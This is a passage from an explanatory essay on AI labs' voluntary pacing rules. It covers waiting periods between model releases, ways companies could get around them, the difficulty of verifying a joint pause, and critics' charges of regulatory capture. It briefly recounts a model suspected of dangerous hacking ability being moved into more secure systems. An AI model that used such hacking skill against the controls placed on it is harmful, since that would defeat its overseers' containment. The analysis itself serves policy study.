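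This wait follows from the premise. Suppose the current model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the next would make it 2.2 times as fast. During a 75-day wait, researchers using the current model get 150 days' worth of work done instead of 165. With the next model, they could make up the difference in about a week. But if the next model would make research 10 times as fast, they get 150 days' worth done instead of 750. The rule therefore delays research only slightly if AI's help grows slowly, and provides a lot of extra time if it grows explosively.

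A company could weaken the rule by releasing several small improvements, none of them "much stronger" than the last. It could also run more experiments during the wait and use the new model to analyse them afterwards. OpenAI's data on its own restrictions suggest that researchers would find such ways around the rule. In August OpenAI had evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and moved work on that model into more secure systems. The computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but use by other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

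Some critics think voluntary delays are far too short to matter. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Most research would continue during the delay, and other companies would keep working. Anthropic itself had written in June that a pause by one lab would mostly change which company was in front.

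A joint pause would need some way to detect cheating. Anthropic argues that this is harder than with nuclear missiles, because a company can hide a training run much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and the same chips have many innocent uses. Whoever secretly continued might gain a permanent lead. Countries needed decades to develop the methods and trust to inspect one another's missiles, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time. This is a good reason to start developing inspection methods immediately, but any company can also use it to justify continuing until those methods exist.

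David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in "AI leaders beg", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can more easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators, and Anthropic had told investors in 2023 that the leaders would soon be too far ahead to catch. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would mainly hold back the companies with the strongest models and give the others time to catch up. Amodei also opposes a general pause, so he disagrees both with Sacks and with those who want the work to stop.

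The main argument for continuing is still the one Sutskever and Leike gave in 2023. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research and help build defences against dangerous AI. That justifies building a model that can help with alignment, but not immediately using it to build a more capable one. Anthropic's 14-day rule reflects this distinction, since it applies only to capabilities research and lets safety researchers use a new model immediately. But two weeks is very little time for them to find anything, even with an assistant that works much faster than they do.
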